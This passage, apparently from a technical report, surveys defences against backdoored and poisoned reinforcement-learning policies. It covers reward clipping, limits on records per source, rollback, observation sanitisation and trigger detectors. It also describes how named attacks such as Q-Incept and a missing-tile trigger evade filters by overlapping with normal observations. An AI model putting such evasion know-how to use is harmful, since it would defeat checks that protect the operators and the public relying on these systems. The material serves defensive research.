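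The range check that Rathbun and colleagues describe catches forged rewards outside the task's natural limits, but it misses the Q-Incept attack and outsiders who cause real failures. Clipping rewards without such a check can destroy evidence of an attack, because it makes a forged reward look ordinary. A firm can keep that evidence by logging each reward before clipping it.

To decide whether to drop an input, a firm can retrain the policy without it and measure how much performance falls. A delivery robot might manage without reading signs, but the trading policy described earlier could not drop every input that other traders can influence, because they can influence 43 of its 45.

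Limiting the number of records from each source can help a great deal when one person supplies much of the data about a rare situation. In the depot, the sender's boxes raise the failure rate among similar-looking training records by about 14 percentage points. If the firm keeps only 20 randomly chosen records from each sender, the rise is about 3 points. However, a sender with six accounts could get around this limit, and the limit would also cause the firm to learn less about its largest honest customers.

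Delaying updates makes it harder for an attacker to learn by trial and error, and gives staff time to review the new policy. They can compare its decisions with the old policy's on a fixed set of situations. Those situations should come from trusted reference data rather than the feedback used in training. Relying on that feedback was a weakness of OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update.

Reviewers of a simulator should follow each command through the code, including any code labelled as randomisation, until the simulator executes it. Checking only whether the physics is accurate would miss the Daze attack because, as Rathbun and colleagues point out, the attack leaves the physics unchanged.

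### Freezing and rolling back a policy

Stopping updates prevents anyone from teaching the system anything new, but it doesn't remove what the system has already learned. A backdoor present when the firm freezes a policy will work for as long as the policy is in use. Freezing can also preserve bad behavior that further clean training would have weakened, as happened in the sample report. Clean training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, though. It reduced the success rate of one of Liu and colleagues' backdoors only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

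Rollback replaces the policy with an earlier version, so the firm has to know roughly when the influence began. If influence like the trading in the Timber Hill case went unnoticed for about 18 weeks, a firm that kept only its last ten weekly versions would have no version from before the influence began. The firm also has to remove the affected records from its training data, or the policy may learn the same behaviour again at the next update. Staff can find those records if the firm has logged which account, place or supplier each one came from.

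### Removing triggers from what a policy observes

A user who can't retrain a supplied policy may be able to filter its observations. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the first such method with a mathematical guarantee. They call it *sanitisation*:

1. Run the policy in an environment known to be free of triggers, and record what it observes.
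2. Find the directions in which these observations vary, meaning the combinations of inputs that change together.
3. In use, keep only the part of each observation that lies along those directions, and pass that to the policy.

In a version of the game Boxing, the policy observed 32 numbers from the game's memory. The trigger set one of them to 255. That number was always 0 in clean play, so the filter removed the change and the policy played normally.

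The guarantee limits how much worse the filtered policy can do than the best policy, even when an attacker shows the trigger:

loss ≤ L / (1 − γ)² × √(discarded variation) + ε

L measures how sharply the policy's choices can change when its observations change slightly. The discarded variation is the normal variation that the filter removes. ε is the error from a limited number of clean observations, and halving ε takes four times as many observations. The number needed also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

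In practice, the method restored normal play in Boxing with at most 24 observations, whereas the researchers used tens of thousands in Breakout, where the policy saw four images of 84×84 pixels. They also had to choose carefully how many directions to keep, because keeping too few removed useful information and keeping too many let the trigger through.

The proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the directions the filter keeps. Vyas and colleagues violated this assumption with a Breakout trigger that looked like a missing tile. Missing tiles are common in Breakout, although this one could not occur in ordinary play. The filter failed to remove the trigger, even with more clean observations or a different number of directions.

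*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this overlap matters. The researchers adapted four attacks to policies that manage mobile networks, using recorded network data. When they confined the triggers to directions that normal data hardly use, the filter restored all the lost performance. This nearly follows from the mathematics, because the filter discards exactly those directions. They then let the triggers overlap with normal signals. They also tried an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal observations and can capture more complicated patterns than the filter.

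| Attack | Part of the trigger outside normal variation | Lost performance restored by the filter | Lost performance restored by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The autoencoder did much better, but nobody had designed these triggers to evade it. Vyas and colleagues' missing tile shows that a defence can fail once an attacker plans for it.

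The reference data used to build the filter must also be clean. When 10% of the observations in it contained the trigger, the performance the filter restored against the overlapping BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero. Against Q-Incept it rose from zero to 33%, so contamination doesn't always help the attacker, but a defender can't rely on it being harmless.

Other defences try to detect a trigger so that a person or a backup system can take over. Vyas and colleagues recorded the normal activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes in the lava task, then raised an alarm when too many neurons left their usual range. With the best settings, the alarm caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without one. A defender who had never seen the trigger would not know which settings were best. Most alarms would also be false if triggers were rare. If one episode in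 1,000 contained a trigger, 100,000 episodes would produce 92 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones.

This detector needs access to the inside of the network. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) needs only the policy's observations and actions. It trains a statistical model on the policy's behaviour in a clean environment, then flags steps where the model's uncertainty is unusually high. Across seven games, it scored a randomly chosen triggered step higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 86% of the time, where 50% is chance. Two older defences scored near 50% on some of the attacks. One of them, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), mentions attackers who adapt to it as a limitation, but argues that adapting would make the attack weaker and easier to notice.

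All these defences need a period of operation that no outsider has influenced, which a firm can arrange more easily in a game or a test cell than on a public street. The defences are also designed to detect triggers, so they would not help the depot, where the robot learned to use a different grip more often and no trigger was involved.

### Learning methods that tolerate false rewards

Some learning methods limit the damage from false rewards without identifying them. Suppose an action always earns 1, but an attacker changes one reward in 100 to −1,000. The average reward falls to −9.01. If true rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1, the learner can clip every reward to that range, which changes the −1,000 to 0 and brings the average to 0.99.

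Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, developed a version of Q-learning for cases where the limits are unknown. It estimates each action's average reward with a *trimmed mean*, which uses some of the rewards to set upper and lower cut-offs and pulls more extreme values back to them. It also rejects estimates outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate. Leaving out constants, the error in the learned values is at most about

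1/√T + √ε

Here T is the number of records and ε is the chance that an attacker replaces any given reward. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so collecting more records doesn't reduce the error caused by someone who always corrupts 1% of them. The researchers prove that no method can avoid an error of order √ε when the rewards are known only to have limited variance.

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), by the same researchers, shows that clipping rewards to known limits makes the error in an average reward grow with ε instead of √ε. At 1% corruption, the error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, again leaving out constants. The newer method also tolerates some false observations of the next state. It collects a large batch of records before each update, because an update based on a single record is noisier and easier to corrupt. These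 results give some theoretical support for clipping and delayed updates.

These proofs cover learners that store their values in tables. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) extends the study of false rewards to learners that approximate values with a formula. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues worked on certifying how well a policy trained on stored logs withstands tampering with some of the recorded episodes.

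Human feedback needs a different approach, because a yes-or-no vote has no extreme values to trim. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers an attacker who sees each honest label and can reverse a limited number of them. The learner needs an upper bound on that number, which a firm can help to establish by limiting how many votes it counts per account. If it counts at most five votes per account and is confident that no attacker controls more than 40 accounts, the bound is 200.

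Outsiders can violate the assumptions behind these methods by concentrating on one situation. In Maity and Mitra's model, every step has the same chance of corruption, and their 2026 proof requires that chance to be below about 8%. The sender in the sample report supplied 0.29% of the depot's training records but 23% of the records that mattered.

The sender's rewards were also true, so neither clipping nor trimming would remove them. Limiting the number of records per sender would reduce their effect, because it doesn't require telling false rewards from true ones.
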